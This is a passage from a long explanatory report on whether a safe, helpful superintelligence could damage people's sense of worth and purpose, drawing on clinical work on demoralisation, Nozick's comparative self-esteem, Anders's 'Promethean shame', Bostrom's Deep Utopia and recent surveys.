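# Demoralisation by helpful superintelligence: could AI that works as hoped damage people's sense of worth and purpose?

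## What demoralisation means and what the worry claims

Demoralisation by helpful superintelligence is a harm that some philosophers and AI researchers expect even if the development of advanced AI goes well. The machines would work, do what people want and be available to everyone, but people would still be worse off in one respect, because they would lose their reasons to think of themselves as capable, needed and in charge of their own lives. Most fears about AI instead concern machines that escape human control, or people who use machines to hurt or rule others.

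In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The range of domains matters as much as the size of the advantage. Nobody minds that a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than they are, because there are so many other things to be good at. A superintelligence would also be better than people at physics and at writing novels, and probably at judging whether someone should change jobs.

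The benevolent case assumes that this superintelligence is safe, acts for people's good and is available to all, and that everyone has enough to live on. Nobody has to think this likely. The assumptions rule out extinction, oppression and poverty, which would each demoralise people for reasons that have little to do with how clever the machines are. Any harm that remains must be harm to self-conception, the way people see themselves and their place in the world. If any does remain, making AI safe and sharing its benefits fairly would leave that problem unsolved.

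As of December 2026, AI falls short of superintelligence, by more in some kinds of work than in others. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI has also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). But the models still struggle with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. Controlling a body is harder still. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot that month, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

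### Demoralisation in the clinic

In everyday speech, demoralisation can be a brief loss of confidence, such as a football team's at half-time. Clinicians use the word for a more serious condition. The American psychiatrist Jerome Frank brought the term into psychiatry to explain why people seek psychotherapy. *General Psychotherapy* (Frank, 1975) describes it as the state of someone who feels unable to cope with a problem that he and the people around him expect him to handle. He loses confidence in himself, often withdraws from other people, loses sight of his long-term goals and concentrates on avoiding the next failure. Frank thought most episodes end by themselves and can do good, since they push a person to look for better solutions. The worry about superintelligence concerns prolonged episodes, which sustain themselves because discouragement hinders recovery.

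Later writers disagree about which part of this picture is central. De Figueiredo (2026), in *The Demoralization Construct in Clinical Practice and Research*, argues that it is "subjective incompetence", a person's sense that they cannot do or express what a stressful situation calls for. If it is not addressed, he argues, this feeling may grow into helplessness and a sense of irrelevance, and then into a loss of meaning or purpose. Clarke and Kissane (2002), in their review of earlier literature, *Demoralization*, called hopelessness the hallmark, though they also used subjective incompetence to distinguish demoralisation from depression. This report uses both elements and defines demoralisation as a lasting state of feeling incapable, together with a loss of purpose or hope. Sadness alone does not qualify, since a widow in deep grief may still feel able to run her life.

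Demoralisation is harder to distinguish from depression, and the two often occur together. Clarke and Kissane's marker for depression is anhedonia, the inability to take pleasure in things. De Figueiredo adds that demoralised people want to act but do not know how, whereas depressed people have little willingness to act even when they can see what would help. For example, a translator whose trade has vanished is demoralised but not depressed if she still enjoys dinner with her friends and would gladly take up something useful, but cannot think what it would be. Sources disagree about where guilt belongs. Frank thought guilt and shame were typical of demoralised people, while *Depressive Spectrum Disorders in Cancer*, a review, associates guilt with depression. De Figueiredo notes that the World Health Organization's classification (ICD-10 and ICD-11) lists demoralisation, but the American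 one (DSM-5-TR) does not. He also cites a study of cancer patients in which demoralisation, but not depression, was associated with a higher risk of suicidal thoughts once the researchers had controlled for mental disorders, so it would be a mistake to treat demoralisation as a milder form of depression.

Researchers usually measure demoralisation with the Demoralization Scale, which Kissane and colleagues developed with 100 patients who had advanced cancer (*Psychometric properties for Persian version Demoralization Scale‐24 (DS‐24) in Iranian cancer patients*). Patients rate 24 items from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time). The scale is based on a model with five parts: disheartenment, loss of meaning, helplessness, a sense of failure, and dysphoria, a general unhappy mood (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Interventions for Demoralization in Patients with Chronic Diseases*).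 A shorter revision has 16 items scored from 0 to 2, for a total between 0 and 32. Half of its items cover meaning and purpose, and the other half cover distress and the ability to cope (*Effect of MDMA-assisted therapy on mood and anxiety symptoms in advanced-stage cancer*, a trial protocol that uses the revision). These halves match the two elements of the definition fairly well.

Papers differ on what counts as a high score. *Incidence and risk factors for suicidal ideation*, a study of Chinese cancer patients, defines moderate demoralisation as 25% to 75% of the maximum score, or 8 to 24 points. *An investigation of the effect of mindfulness-integrated cognitive behavior therapy on demoralization* counts 4 to 10 points as moderate and 11 or more as high. A patient with 12 points is therefore moderately demoralised in one paper and highly demoralised in the other. A claim that AI has demoralised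 a third of the population would need to state which bands it used. The scale is also still used mainly with cancer patients. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric validation of the short-form mandarin Chinese demoralization scale*, enrolled 1,050 cancer patients to produce a quicker version for busy oncology clinics. De Figueiredo reports that a separate set of diagnostic criteria, the DCPR, has been used in general populations.

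The clinical concept of demoralisation may not fit the case of a benevolent superintelligence. Taken literally, Frank's model seems to favour the optimist. He held that people become demoralised when stress exceeds their capacity to cope. A benevolent superintelligence would cure diseases, pay the bills and give excellent advice, so stress should fall and coping should get easier. His definition also depends on expectations, and nobody expects a human to match a superintelligence.

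That reply has two gaps. Frank himself counted among the stresses of American life the collapse of the values and institutions that used to quiet people's anxiety about their own insignificance, and better medicine does nothing about that. Expectations may also persist after the reasons for them have gone. Someone who grew up believing that a decent adult earns his place can go on demanding it of himself long after everyone else has stopped. Palliative care offers a rough parallel. *Demoralization syndrome* (2001), which proposed the diagnosis for palliative patients, linked their sense of incompetence to feelings of dependency and of being a burden. Patients who are cared for well still depend on that care. But these patients were also gravely ill, so the parallel can show that the mechanism exists and little about how common it would be among healthy people with a superintelligent assistant.

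### Self-efficacy and two kinds of self-respect

Three further terms help specify what a superintelligence might damage. Self-efficacy is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a situation requires. The belief is about particular tasks, so a man may be sure he can change a flat tyre and sure he cannot fill in his tax return. His belief about the tyre involves no comparison with other people, so he can hold it even though a mechanic would be quicker.

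In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two forms of self-respect. Appraisal self-respect means valuing oneself for one's abilities, character or achievements. A home baker who has mastered sourdough thinks a little better of herself, but a run of flat loaves can undo that. Recognition self-respect means regarding oneself as a person with full moral standing, whatever one's abilities. A hospital patient shows it when her doctor discusses her treatment with her son as if she weren't there, and she interrupts to say that the decision is hers.

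Much of the later disagreement depends on which of these is threatened. A machine that bakes better than anyone might well lower the baker's appraisal self-respect, but it is much less obvious how its skill could give the patient a reason to doubt her standing.

### Three separate claims

The general worry that AI will leave people feeling useless runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

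1. People are outthought. Whatever a person is proud of knowing or working out, the AI does better. The supposed route to harm is upward comparison, which means judging oneself against someone or something that performs better, and the likely casualties are self-efficacy and appraisal self-respect.
2. People are not needed. This is redundancy, the condition in which human effort is no longer required to bring about a result. Here the casualty is purpose. Someone who never compared herself with anyone could still find that nothing depends on what she does.
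3. People are not in charge. Agency is the capacity to form aims of one's own and to affect what happens by acting on them, and a guardian that always knows best might crowd it out. Some philosophers add domination: being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does.

In ordinary life, each of these conditions already occurs without the others. A junior doctor on a brilliant consultant's ward is outthought every day, yet the patients need her and she runs her own life. A pensioner with grown-up children may have nobody who needs his work, but he still answers to no one. A conscript is badly needed but is in charge of almost nothing. None of these people is bound to be demoralised, so each claim must also show how the fact about AI would lead to demoralisation. Superintelligence would be unusual in making all three conditions hold at once, for everybody, with no prospect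 of ending. It is an open question whether people who bear one condition well could bear all three together, and these everyday cases cannot settle it.

### Gradual disempowerment, unemployment and the word "catastrophe"

The closest idea to this worry in AI research is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine revolt. Societies serve human interests today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need human labour and thought. Once AI supplies that labour and thought more cheaply, the second reason disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Pressures in one area then spread to the others, and at the extreme people can no longer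 secure even food and shelter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That objection doesn't apply to the demoralisation question, because superintelligence is a premise of the question.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm in which institutions stop giving people what they want. In the benevolent case, institutions keep doing so, and any harm is to how people regard themselves. Either harm could happen without the other; a population might lose all influence and still feel very good about itself. The two are closest in what the paper calls relative disempowerment, where people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level.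 Their complaint resembles the claim that people are not in charge, but it would stand even if no one ever felt demoralised.

Unemployment is also different from redundancy. Losing a job usually means losing income, which the benevolent case rules out by assumption. Redundancy also extends beyond paid work, since it would include the parent whose child prefers the AI's help with homework and the volunteer whose charity runs better without her. A government could keep everyone employed in jobs that achieve nothing, and those workers would still be redundant. Studies of unemployed people are still among the best evidence available, but they mix the effects of losing purpose with those of losing money and status.

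It is doubtful that demoralisation should be classed as a non-catastrophic risk, even though nobody dies or goes hungry. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and also any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. If people everywhere stopped attempting anything difficult and never started again, that could meet the definition, however comfortable their lives were. The loss would have to be permanent, though, and Frank thought most demoralisation passes, while de Figueiredo regards it as treatable, presumably more so with a superintelligent therapist. It also matters whether humanity's potential is for great things to happen, which the AI could bring about, or for human beings to do them, in which case the AI's successes are no substitute. "Non-catastrophic" accurately describes how the harm would arrive, without violence or want, but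 using the term prejudges how large the harm would be. "The benevolent case" is safer because it describes only the AI and the conditions people live in.

### What experts and the public expect

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invites technology experts to answer a few set questions and write essays. For *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), 301 experts predicted how AI would change twelve human traits within a decade. *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, also from Elon University, covers a poll of US adults on the same subject. Three of the twelve traits correspond roughly to the three claims.

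| Expected effect of AI by 2035 | Experts: more negative / more positive | US adults: more negative / more positive |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's native abilities | 48% / 16% | 43% / 17% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% / 18% | 42% / 9% |
| Individual agency | 44% / 29% | 49% / 11% |

A plurality of experts expected harm on each of the three, though the center's summary says "most" did. Many of the rest expected an even mixture of harm and benefit. The gap between pessimists and optimists is widest for confidence among experts and for agency among the public.

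A year later, the loss of human agency had become the experts' greatest concern, according to *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), which drew responses from 386 of the more than 4,000 experts invited. About 45% of respondents thought people would have little or no resilience to the change they foresaw. The report also warns of a "psychological crisis of irrelevance" if people lose their work identity and economic security.

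These figures are weak evidence about the benevolent case. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and the center itself calls the exercise non-scientific. A more serious problem is that the experts were mostly picturing AI that serves somebody else, such as opaque systems that decide on loans and job applications, or assistants that steer their users for a company's benefit. Nobody knows how many of the 386 would still be worried if such systems were ruled out. The essays are more useful because some of them do imagine AI that helps. In the center's *Essays Part I* (2025), the research scientist Eric Saund expects "crises of purpose and meaning" once intelligence no longer sets humans apart, and thinks people will practise everyday mental skills as a hobby. Rabia Yasmeen, a consultant writing in the same collection, imagines assistants that save each person 2,190 hours a year, which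 people then spend on family, nature and travel. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation, recommends a steadier identity in the center's *Cultivating Human Agency*: "I am not my output, I am not my speed". In Darwall's terms, he is advising people to rely less on appraisal self-respect.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), the most recent of the Elon surveys, covers both predictions and experience. It polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Given a choice of two statements, 64% agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% agreed that AI will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. The word "routine" appears only in the hopeful option, so the two groups may have had different futures in mind as well as different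 opinions about them.

Users' accounts of their own lives are much more positive. 37% said AI had improved their self-confidence, and 7% said it had worsened it. Only 5% reported feeling useless always or very often when they think about AI, and 7% obsolete, even though 56% believed the models were smarter than they were. This counts against the simplest form of the claim about being outthought, which is that believing a machine is smarter is enough to damage a person's sense of worth. It has much less bearing on the other two claims, because these users still decide what to ask for, and in May 2026 most of what they did all day still needed a person.

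## The view that being outthought damages human self-worth

Many people who use chatbots believe the machine is smarter than they are, and few of them report feeling useless. Writers who expect superintelligence to damage self-worth can accept this, because most people are still better than today's models at something. Their four-step argument is about a machine that is better than people at nearly everything and always available.

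1. People esteem themselves partly by comparing themselves with others. This is an empirical claim about psychology.
2. Human beings, as a kind, have prized themselves for their thinking. This is also empirical. It concerns history, and how many people share the attitude today.
3. A superintelligence open to everyone would outthink every human being, and people would run into that fact many times a day. The outthinking follows from Bostrom's definition. The frequency is a forecast, since people might stop noticing, much as drivers have with satnavs that know every road in the country.
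4. People would therefore keep losing a comparison they care about, and would esteem themselves less. This looks like a conclusion, but it holds only if people compare themselves with machines at all, which is another empirical matter. Few sprinters feel slow beside a motorbike.

A later section describes psychologists' experiments on that last point. Even if every step of the argument holds, the result is lower appraisal self-respect, which is not yet demoralisation, because someone can think less of her own cleverness for years and still run her life well.

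The argument is also sometimes about a person's pride in being good at something and sometimes about pride in belonging to the cleverest species on the planet. A superintelligence could hurt either kind of pride without hurting the other, and the best-known philosophical example concerns only pride in one's own ability.

### Nozick's basketball player

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why an envious person would prefer a rival to have less, even when the rival's loss brings him no gain. His answer was that another person's success can lower one's opinion of oneself. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball jump shots in 150 tries, while everyone else there can sink only one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good at it until Jerry West, one of the best professional players of the day, arrives.

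The villager still makes one shot in ten and is still fifteen times as accurate as his neighbours, who would still pick him first for a village team. His self-efficacy has no reason to change either, because he can do what he believed he could do. But he now knows of a better performance, so he grades himself lower. Nozick thought he would conclude that he had never been much good, because people judge how well they do something only by comparing it with how others do it or could do it.

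The reply that the villager has only lost an illusion is weaker when applied to superintelligence. West was sinking shots all along, and the villager was very good only by the standards of a place with no competition. But a translator who was among the best in the world in 2015 was right to think so. If a machine later surpasses her, it raises the standard without showing that she was wrong about her past ability.

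Nozick's second example is closer to AI. A mathematician works hard, occasionally thinks up an interesting conjecture and sometimes proves a nice theorem. He then discovers a group of people who settle his conjectures almost at once, with elegant proofs, and who produce much deeper theorems of their own. Nozick remarked that such a person might wish they would at least stop showing their ability in front of him. He also observed that people can easily ignore someone far away who has achieved more, so long as they do not face him daily. This supports the forecast about frequency. West will presumably go home at some point, but an assistant on the villager's phone will not. (Mathematicians now face something like this with AI, and their reactions belong to the later section on chess, Go and mathematics.)

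On Nozick's account, making people cleverer would not solve the problem. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Nozick replied that the average person would then not think himself very good at what those men did, since everyone else would be at the same level. So if a superintelligence doubled everyone's mathematical ability, people might not think any better of their own mathematics.

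The philosopher Andrew Mason challenged this view in a 1990 article, which John Danaher discusses in *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Mason pointed out that some activities supply their own standards. A boatbuilder can find out whether she is any good by putting her boat in the water. People can also take pride in doing as well as they are able. Danaher knows he will never play golf like Tiger Woods, but he can be proud of playing as well as he can. Nozick's answer to this second point was that telling someone he has fulfilled more of his potential than most people still ranks him against others, on a different scale. Mason replied that if people could judge whether someone had done his best only by comparing him with others, they would struggle to tell a person who had developed a talent from one who had started with more of it.

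Mason seems right that self-esteem does not have to be comparative. But the worry about AI depends only on the weaker claim that it often is, and Danaher grants that many people stay caught up in rankings. The boat example is also less reassuring than it looks, because floating is a low standard. Danaher notes that a builder who has met it may start comparing her boat's beauty with that of other boats. Such standards protect beginners better than experts, whose boats have floated for years and who now care about being excellent.

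Rankings can hurt people's self-esteem. Pablo Gilabert, in *Self-Esteem and Competition*, says that empirical research suggests competition has a strong tendency to undermine it. It is uncertain how far this applies to a benevolent superintelligence, which would be more capable than people but would not compete with them for jobs, prizes or university places.

### A rival that leads on every dimension

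Nozick did propose a remedy. In his model, people differ along many dimensions that they value, such as wit, cooking or jump shots. Each person has a factual score on each dimension, gives that score a grade from excellent to awful, and weights the dimension by how much it matters to her. In the simplest version her opinion of herself is the weighted sum:

self-estimate = (weight₁ × grade₁) + (weight₂ × grade₂) + …

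If a whole society agrees on how much each dimension matters, people who score badly on the important ones will feel inferior. Nozick therefore hoped for a society without such agreement, in which each person could find something that some others also think important and that she does reasonably well. He doubted that a central campaign could bring this about, because the more support it won, the more people would rank each other by their contributions to it.

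To see how the remedy works, suppose Ana scores 8 out of 10 for cooking and 3 for chess, Ben scores the reverse, and their grades match their scores. Ana gives cooking 80% of the weight, so she rates herself at 7 and Ben at 4. Ben gives chess 80% of the weight, so he rates himself at 7 and Ana at 4. Both can think well of themselves without making an error.

A machine that scores 10 for both would get 10 overall, whatever weights Ana and Ben chose. Adding dimensions does not help if the machine leads on those too, because no positive weights can put a person ahead of a machine that beats them on everything. So the remedy fails as a way of winning the comparison with a superintelligence.

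People can still compare their skills with each other's even if a superintelligence outperforms them all. Ana is still a better cook than Ben, but whether that is enough for her depends on whom she compares herself with. Nozick wrote that people grade themselves by what they believe about "other similar beings". He could leave that phrase vague because his example compared a villager who plays basketball with the professional player Jerry West, and the two are obviously similar. If people do not regard a superintelligence as a similar being, Ana can go on being proud of her cooking.

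Some of Nozick's other remarks favour the optimist. He thought that people get no self-esteem from what everyone has, so nobody feels proud of having an opposable thumb or being able to speak. First-year students at a prestigious college feel less proud of being there once everyone they know is there too. Shame might fade in the same way, since being less clever than the machine would not set anyone apart if it were true of every human being. But everyone in the mountain village was also worse than West, and Nozick still expected the local champion to mind. He did not say when a newcomer resets the standard for a whole group and when its members keep measuring themselves against each other. AI's effect on self-worth depends a good deal on whether people come to see the machine as another competitor or as part of their surroundings, like a calculator.

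A second way out is that Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains rather than all of them, which leaves room for exceptions. A superintelligence might write a better eulogy than the dead man's oldest friend, but it never shared a flat with him. Such exceptions rest on history and relationships more than on ability, so they support a different kind of worth from the one the villager lost. They may also be unevenly spread. Nozick warned that envy could get worse as people differ on fewer dimensions, because more people will find that they do well on none. He suggested that if wealth stopped mattering, people might compare themselves on other things, such as looks, athletic prowess, physical grace and sympathy with others. If cleverness stopped mattering, a plain, awkward teenager who was brilliant at physics might lose her best reason for liking herself, while a witty and good-looking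 one would lose little.

### Blows to the pride of a species

In a classic 1917 paper, Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt human self-love three blows. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin placed human beings among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed, in Freud's view, that people do not fully control their own minds. Superintelligence would be an obvious fourth blow, since the first three left human beings as the best thinkers around.

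The list also gives some reason for calm. Freud was describing the history of ideas and did not measure anyone's self-esteem. People may have found it upsetting to learn that the Earth goes round the Sun, but it doesn't upset anyone now. An optimist could expect the same to happen with superintelligence after a generation or two. The pessimist's best answer is that astronomy has little effect on daily life, whereas AI can help with tasks as personal as rewriting a wedding speech.

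In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), the philosopher Günther Anders argued that machines were already affecting people more intimately. Anders had studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger and had fled Nazi Germany in 1933. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) recounts that he dedicated the book to his father, the psychologist William Stern, now remembered mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient. Anders's book was not available in full in English until 2025.

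Anders named the feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan of Greek myth who gave people fire. *Günther Anders*, a study of his thought, defines it as the shame people feel at the "embarrassingly high quality" of the things they have made. The blog Desperado Philosophy quotes another part of the idea, that people are ashamed of having been "born instead of made". Human bodies tire and break down, and nobody designed them for the job. Anders thought this shame grows stronger when a person first sees a computer at work.

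Promethean shame differs from the villager's disappointment, because the villager could in principle improve with practice. Someone who is ashamed of being an organism can do nothing about it except become something else. According to Dawsey, Anders held that industrial workers longed to overcome their physical limits to meet the demands of production. Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, complains that Anders blames mechanisation for this and neglects capitalism. If Dawsey is right, the benevolent case should remove much of the shame, since no foreman would set the pace by the machine and no worker would lose wages by falling behind. If Anders is right, the shame would remain, and it might deepen because the machines would be even better.

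Anders based his claim on his own observation, and after seven decades of computers there is still no clear sign that most people are ashamed of having been born. Nevertheless, the reviewer who chose his book for RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) thought it more penetrating than anything now being written about AI, and recommended using the phrase "Promethean shame" in debates about AI.

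The closest precedents for thinking about superintelligence come from speculation about aliens. In a 1960 report for NASA on the social effects of space exploration, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, speculated that scientists and engineers might suffer most from the discovery of superior beings, because their professions are tied to mastering nature more than to understanding and expressing human life. By that reasoning, a novelist should be safer than a chemist. This distinction made sense for aliens, who would presumably know little about human life, but it makes much less sense for a machine trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

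George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, gave a more personal version at a 1972 symposium on extraterrestrial life. He said he could imagine no nightmare more terrifying than making contact with a superior technology in space. Other scientists looked forward to learning from such a civilisation, but Wald valued human knowledge partly because people had worked it out for themselves. He hated the thought of attaching humanity to a more advanced civilisation as if by an umbilical cord, and the more freely the aliens shared their answers, the worse it would be. He dreaded being outclassed, but he also feared that human inquiry would become pointless, a loss someone could feel without ever having cared about being the cleverest.

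### The argument since 2025

The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit brought the argument to a wide audience in May 2025 with an essay in The Free Press. Balwit is chief of staff to the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They asked what exactly is special about human minds and what is left for the species to do (quoted in Lee Rainie, 2025, *The mixed impact AI systems will have*). The day after the essay appeared, Bari Weiss (2025), in *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, described its subject as the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced. She also promised an age of unprecedented flourishing. The two predictions are compatible, and together they come close to the benevolent case.

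Balwit's own account, which Cowen reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025), resembles that of Nozick's villager. She used to pride herself on writing quickly, at up to 2,000 words an hour. Claude is far faster, and she wrote that it easily does "what used to make me feel uniquely valuable". She still wrote better than the models, so on Nozick's account she could have moved her pride from speed to quality, but she expected to lose that lead soon as well. She also admitted that she sometimes takes a tough question to the model instead of her partner, whose brilliance is a large part of why they are together. This harm is less familiar, because the model had begun to outdo her partner at something she loves him for.

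This is good evidence that the reaction exists but weak evidence of how common it is, because few people spend their days as close to the newest models as Balwit does. She also described herself as conflicted, impressed and humbled, which does not amount to demoralisation.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied the argument to humanity as a whole at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He warned that if people keep defining themselves by their ability to think in words, their identity will collapse. Brian Boyd made a similar conditional claim in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of the Council on AI Ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He wrote that if to be human is to be an inferior computer, then human obsolescence is "as inevitable as the next software update".

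Both warnings depend on a condition that the council rejects. Boyd points out that people already talk about a "data dump", or say that their memory is full, as though the mind were an information processor. Plato described reason as a charioteer, and Enlightenment thinkers prized the kind of deliberation that lets citizens govern themselves. By those standards, a faster processor is not automatically a better mind. It is fair to ask which kind of thinking people have prized in themselves, but the distinction gives their self-worth limited protection, because a superintelligence as Bostrom defined it would also deliberate better than people do.

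The council's stronger evidence is the unease itself, which it considers a reason to reflect rather than proof of harm. One of its cases is the poet Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness. At first she found that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency, but she grew more uncomfortable as its help improved. She uploaded her own books so that it could imitate her style, and when it began to return sharper versions of what she was trying to say, she felt "as if I were somehow now derivative".

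The boldest claim comes from Gregory Conti, a political scientist at Princeton, who argued in Compact in 2026 that AI has already changed humanity's place in the cosmos because humans are no longer the only beings with language. He doubts that anyone can guarantee AI will be safe, but he expects moral and cultural harm even if someone could. Earlier inventions, he says, made particular material processes more efficient, whereas developers expect AI to surpass everybody in creative and cognitive work. If the change has already happened, though, most of the chatbot users in the Elon University poll seem calm about it. Conti could answer that a loss of standing is bad whether or not anyone feels it, just as a man is worse off if his friends mock him behind his back, even if he never finds out. That may be true, but it would be a claim about human dignity rather than a prediction about how people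 will see themselves.

### Living among one's betters

The most obvious objection is that nearly everyone already lives among people cleverer than they are. A country doctor knows that the university hospital has better diagnosticians, and an amateur pianist can hear Martha Argerich whenever she likes, yet both keep their sense of worth. If a person can bear being the ten-millionth-best pianist in the world, it is hard to see why ranking one place lower should matter.

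Defenders of the argument have two replies. The first is that a superintelligence would be much closer to people than most human experts are. The doctor is the best diagnostician in her village, and she sees the specialists only twice a year, at conferences. Nozick noticed that distant success is easy to ignore. A superintelligence would be in her consulting room, and her patient may have already asked it for a diagnosis. Recordings suggest that closeness does not always discourage people, since they bring the world's finest pianists into people's living rooms and people still take lessons. But a superintelligence could also listen to an amateur play and show her what she should have done differently, which a recording cannot do.

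The second reply is that a human genius reflects credit on the species. When Einstein worked out general relativity, people who could not follow a page of it could still feel that human beings had done something marvellous. When a machine does the equivalent, the thinker is not one of us. Superintelligence would therefore change something that a cleverer colleague does not. If the best physicists, novelists and judges are all machines, people have lost a source of pride that even the least gifted could share.

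It is uncertain how much pride people draw from belonging to a gifted species. Nozick's remark about thumbs suggests that belonging to one does little for their self-esteem. But football supporters say "we won" about matches they only watched, which suggests that people can take pride in what others in their group achieve. If so, they could presumably take pride in AI too. Humans built the machines and wrote the text they learned from, so a superintelligence could be the greatest human achievement, and its discoveries could please us the way a daughter's success pleases her parents.

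Anders had an answer to this, at least for ordinary people. In a passage that Desperado Philosophy quotes, he wrote that manufactured goods are "simply 'there'" for the people who buy them, and are more likely to prove the buyer's insufficiency than his power. Most people did not build the AI, but most people did not discover relativity either. Anyone who thinks ordinary people can share in Einstein's glory but not in the engineers' needs to explain the difference. The best available explanation is that people identify with whoever does the thinking, and only weakly with whoever built the thinker. People would also find it harder to claim credit if each generation of machines designed the next.

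The people who make this argument may also have more to lose than most. They include an economist, a historian, a political theorist and a woman who prided herself on her prose. In Nozick's village, the champion suffers when West arrives, but his neighbours, who sink one shot in 150, already knew that they were bad at basketball. If the parallel holds, superintelligence would most hurt people who have staked their self-respect on being clever, and it might hardly bother a bricklayer who has never thought of himself as an intellectual.

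But many people are the best at something small among the people they know. One woman's whole family has called her about sick houseplants for thirty years. She has never compared herself with a botanist. Then her nephew photographs a plant's yellow leaves and gets a diagnosis from an AI on his phone, which is right more often than she is.

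## The view that purpose fails when human effort is not needed

The woman whose family phoned her about sick houseplants may mind that they have stopped calling, even if she doesn't mind that an AI knows more about plants than she does. For thirty years her help kept her relatives' plants healthier, but the plants would now do just as well without it.

The redundancy argument is about this second kind of loss. People get much of their sense of purpose from making a difference, meaning that something would go worse or not happen if they stopped. A superintelligence open to everyone could do nearly all the things that now depend on people at least as well as they can. Human effort would then make hardly any difference, and people would lose their sense of purpose.

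The argument's first premise is a psychological claim, which evidence on unemployment and cash payments can partly test. The argument also assumes that people could not find purpose elsewhere, and most of the philosophical debate is about that assumption. Philosophers usually ask whether life in such a world would have a point, whereas demoralisation depends on whether people feel that it does. Someone building a perpetual-motion machine may feel a strong sense of purpose although the machine cannot work, and a nurse can save lives while feeling that her work is pointless. The philosophical question still matters here because people who conclude that their efforts don't matter find it hard to keep feeling that they do.

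### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what might happen if AI goes right. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. The book consists mostly of lectures by a fictional older Bostrom. In his review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) notes that Bostrom tries out many ideas without systematically defending a central thesis.

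In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. According to Hammerton, Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem, which a society could solve by teaching people to use their leisure well. Some people have already lived this way. In *Book Review*, his account of Bostrom's book, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of the stereotypical British aristocrat, who walks his dog and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He produces nothing that anyone would pay for, but he is probably fairly happy.

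Deep redundancy extends to leisure and parenting too. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that get people fit while they sleep, so nobody has to exercise for their health. Editing the brain directly could replace study. Shopping loses its point if the AI always chooses a coat that the buyer likes better than the one she would have picked. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom even calls it quite conceivable that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

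These examples suggest that people value fewer activities for their own sake than they think. If a pill were as good for the heart as running, a man who says he simply loves running may find that he loved it partly for that benefit. He might then run less, or run just as much but no longer feel virtuous about it.

Deep redundancy also requires technologies that a superintelligence might take a long time to build. Nick Bostrom told the podcaster Johnathan Bi that downloading a skill would mean reading and rewriting perhaps trillions of connections in a brain without changing the owner's personality (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, 2025). Until that is possible, the best way to learn is still to read, think and talk. So in the early years of the benevolent case, French would still take effort to learn, and only the learner could make that effort. The argument that purpose fails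 is strongest for tasks whose results one person can hand to another, such as a diagnosis or a meal, and weaker for anything a person has to do with her own body or mind.

### Pleasure, artificial purpose and other people

Bostrom's reply to deep redundancy has five layers, each for people whom the previous one leaves unsatisfied.

The first layer is pleasure. Technology this advanced could make people feel wonderful all day without harming them. Demoralisation is a state of mind, so this would end it almost by definition, but many people would think it only hid the problem. The second layer is therefore rich experience, such as appreciating great art with a much better mind than anyone has now. The third is activity that people find worthwhile in itself. For those who also want something to strive for, Bostrom adds artificial purpose, which means taking on a goal in order to have one. Climbing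 Everest on foot is an example, since a helicopter could be used instead.

The last layer is social and cultural. *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis's review in Arena Magazine, describes the "gift of purpose" a person can receive from a friend who needs her in particular to do something. Traditions can also give people purpose. Alexander writes that nobody can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that if a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope.

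Alexander sees the sequence as a search for purposes that don't feel like cheating, and he finds the later ones gimmicky. Suppose Ann promises to be miserable unless Bob climbs Everest, and has her brain altered so that she will keep the promise. Bob's climb now makes a real difference to Ann, but only because she arranged for it to. Alexander thinks a World Cup is a more natural version, because a whole community already cares who wins.

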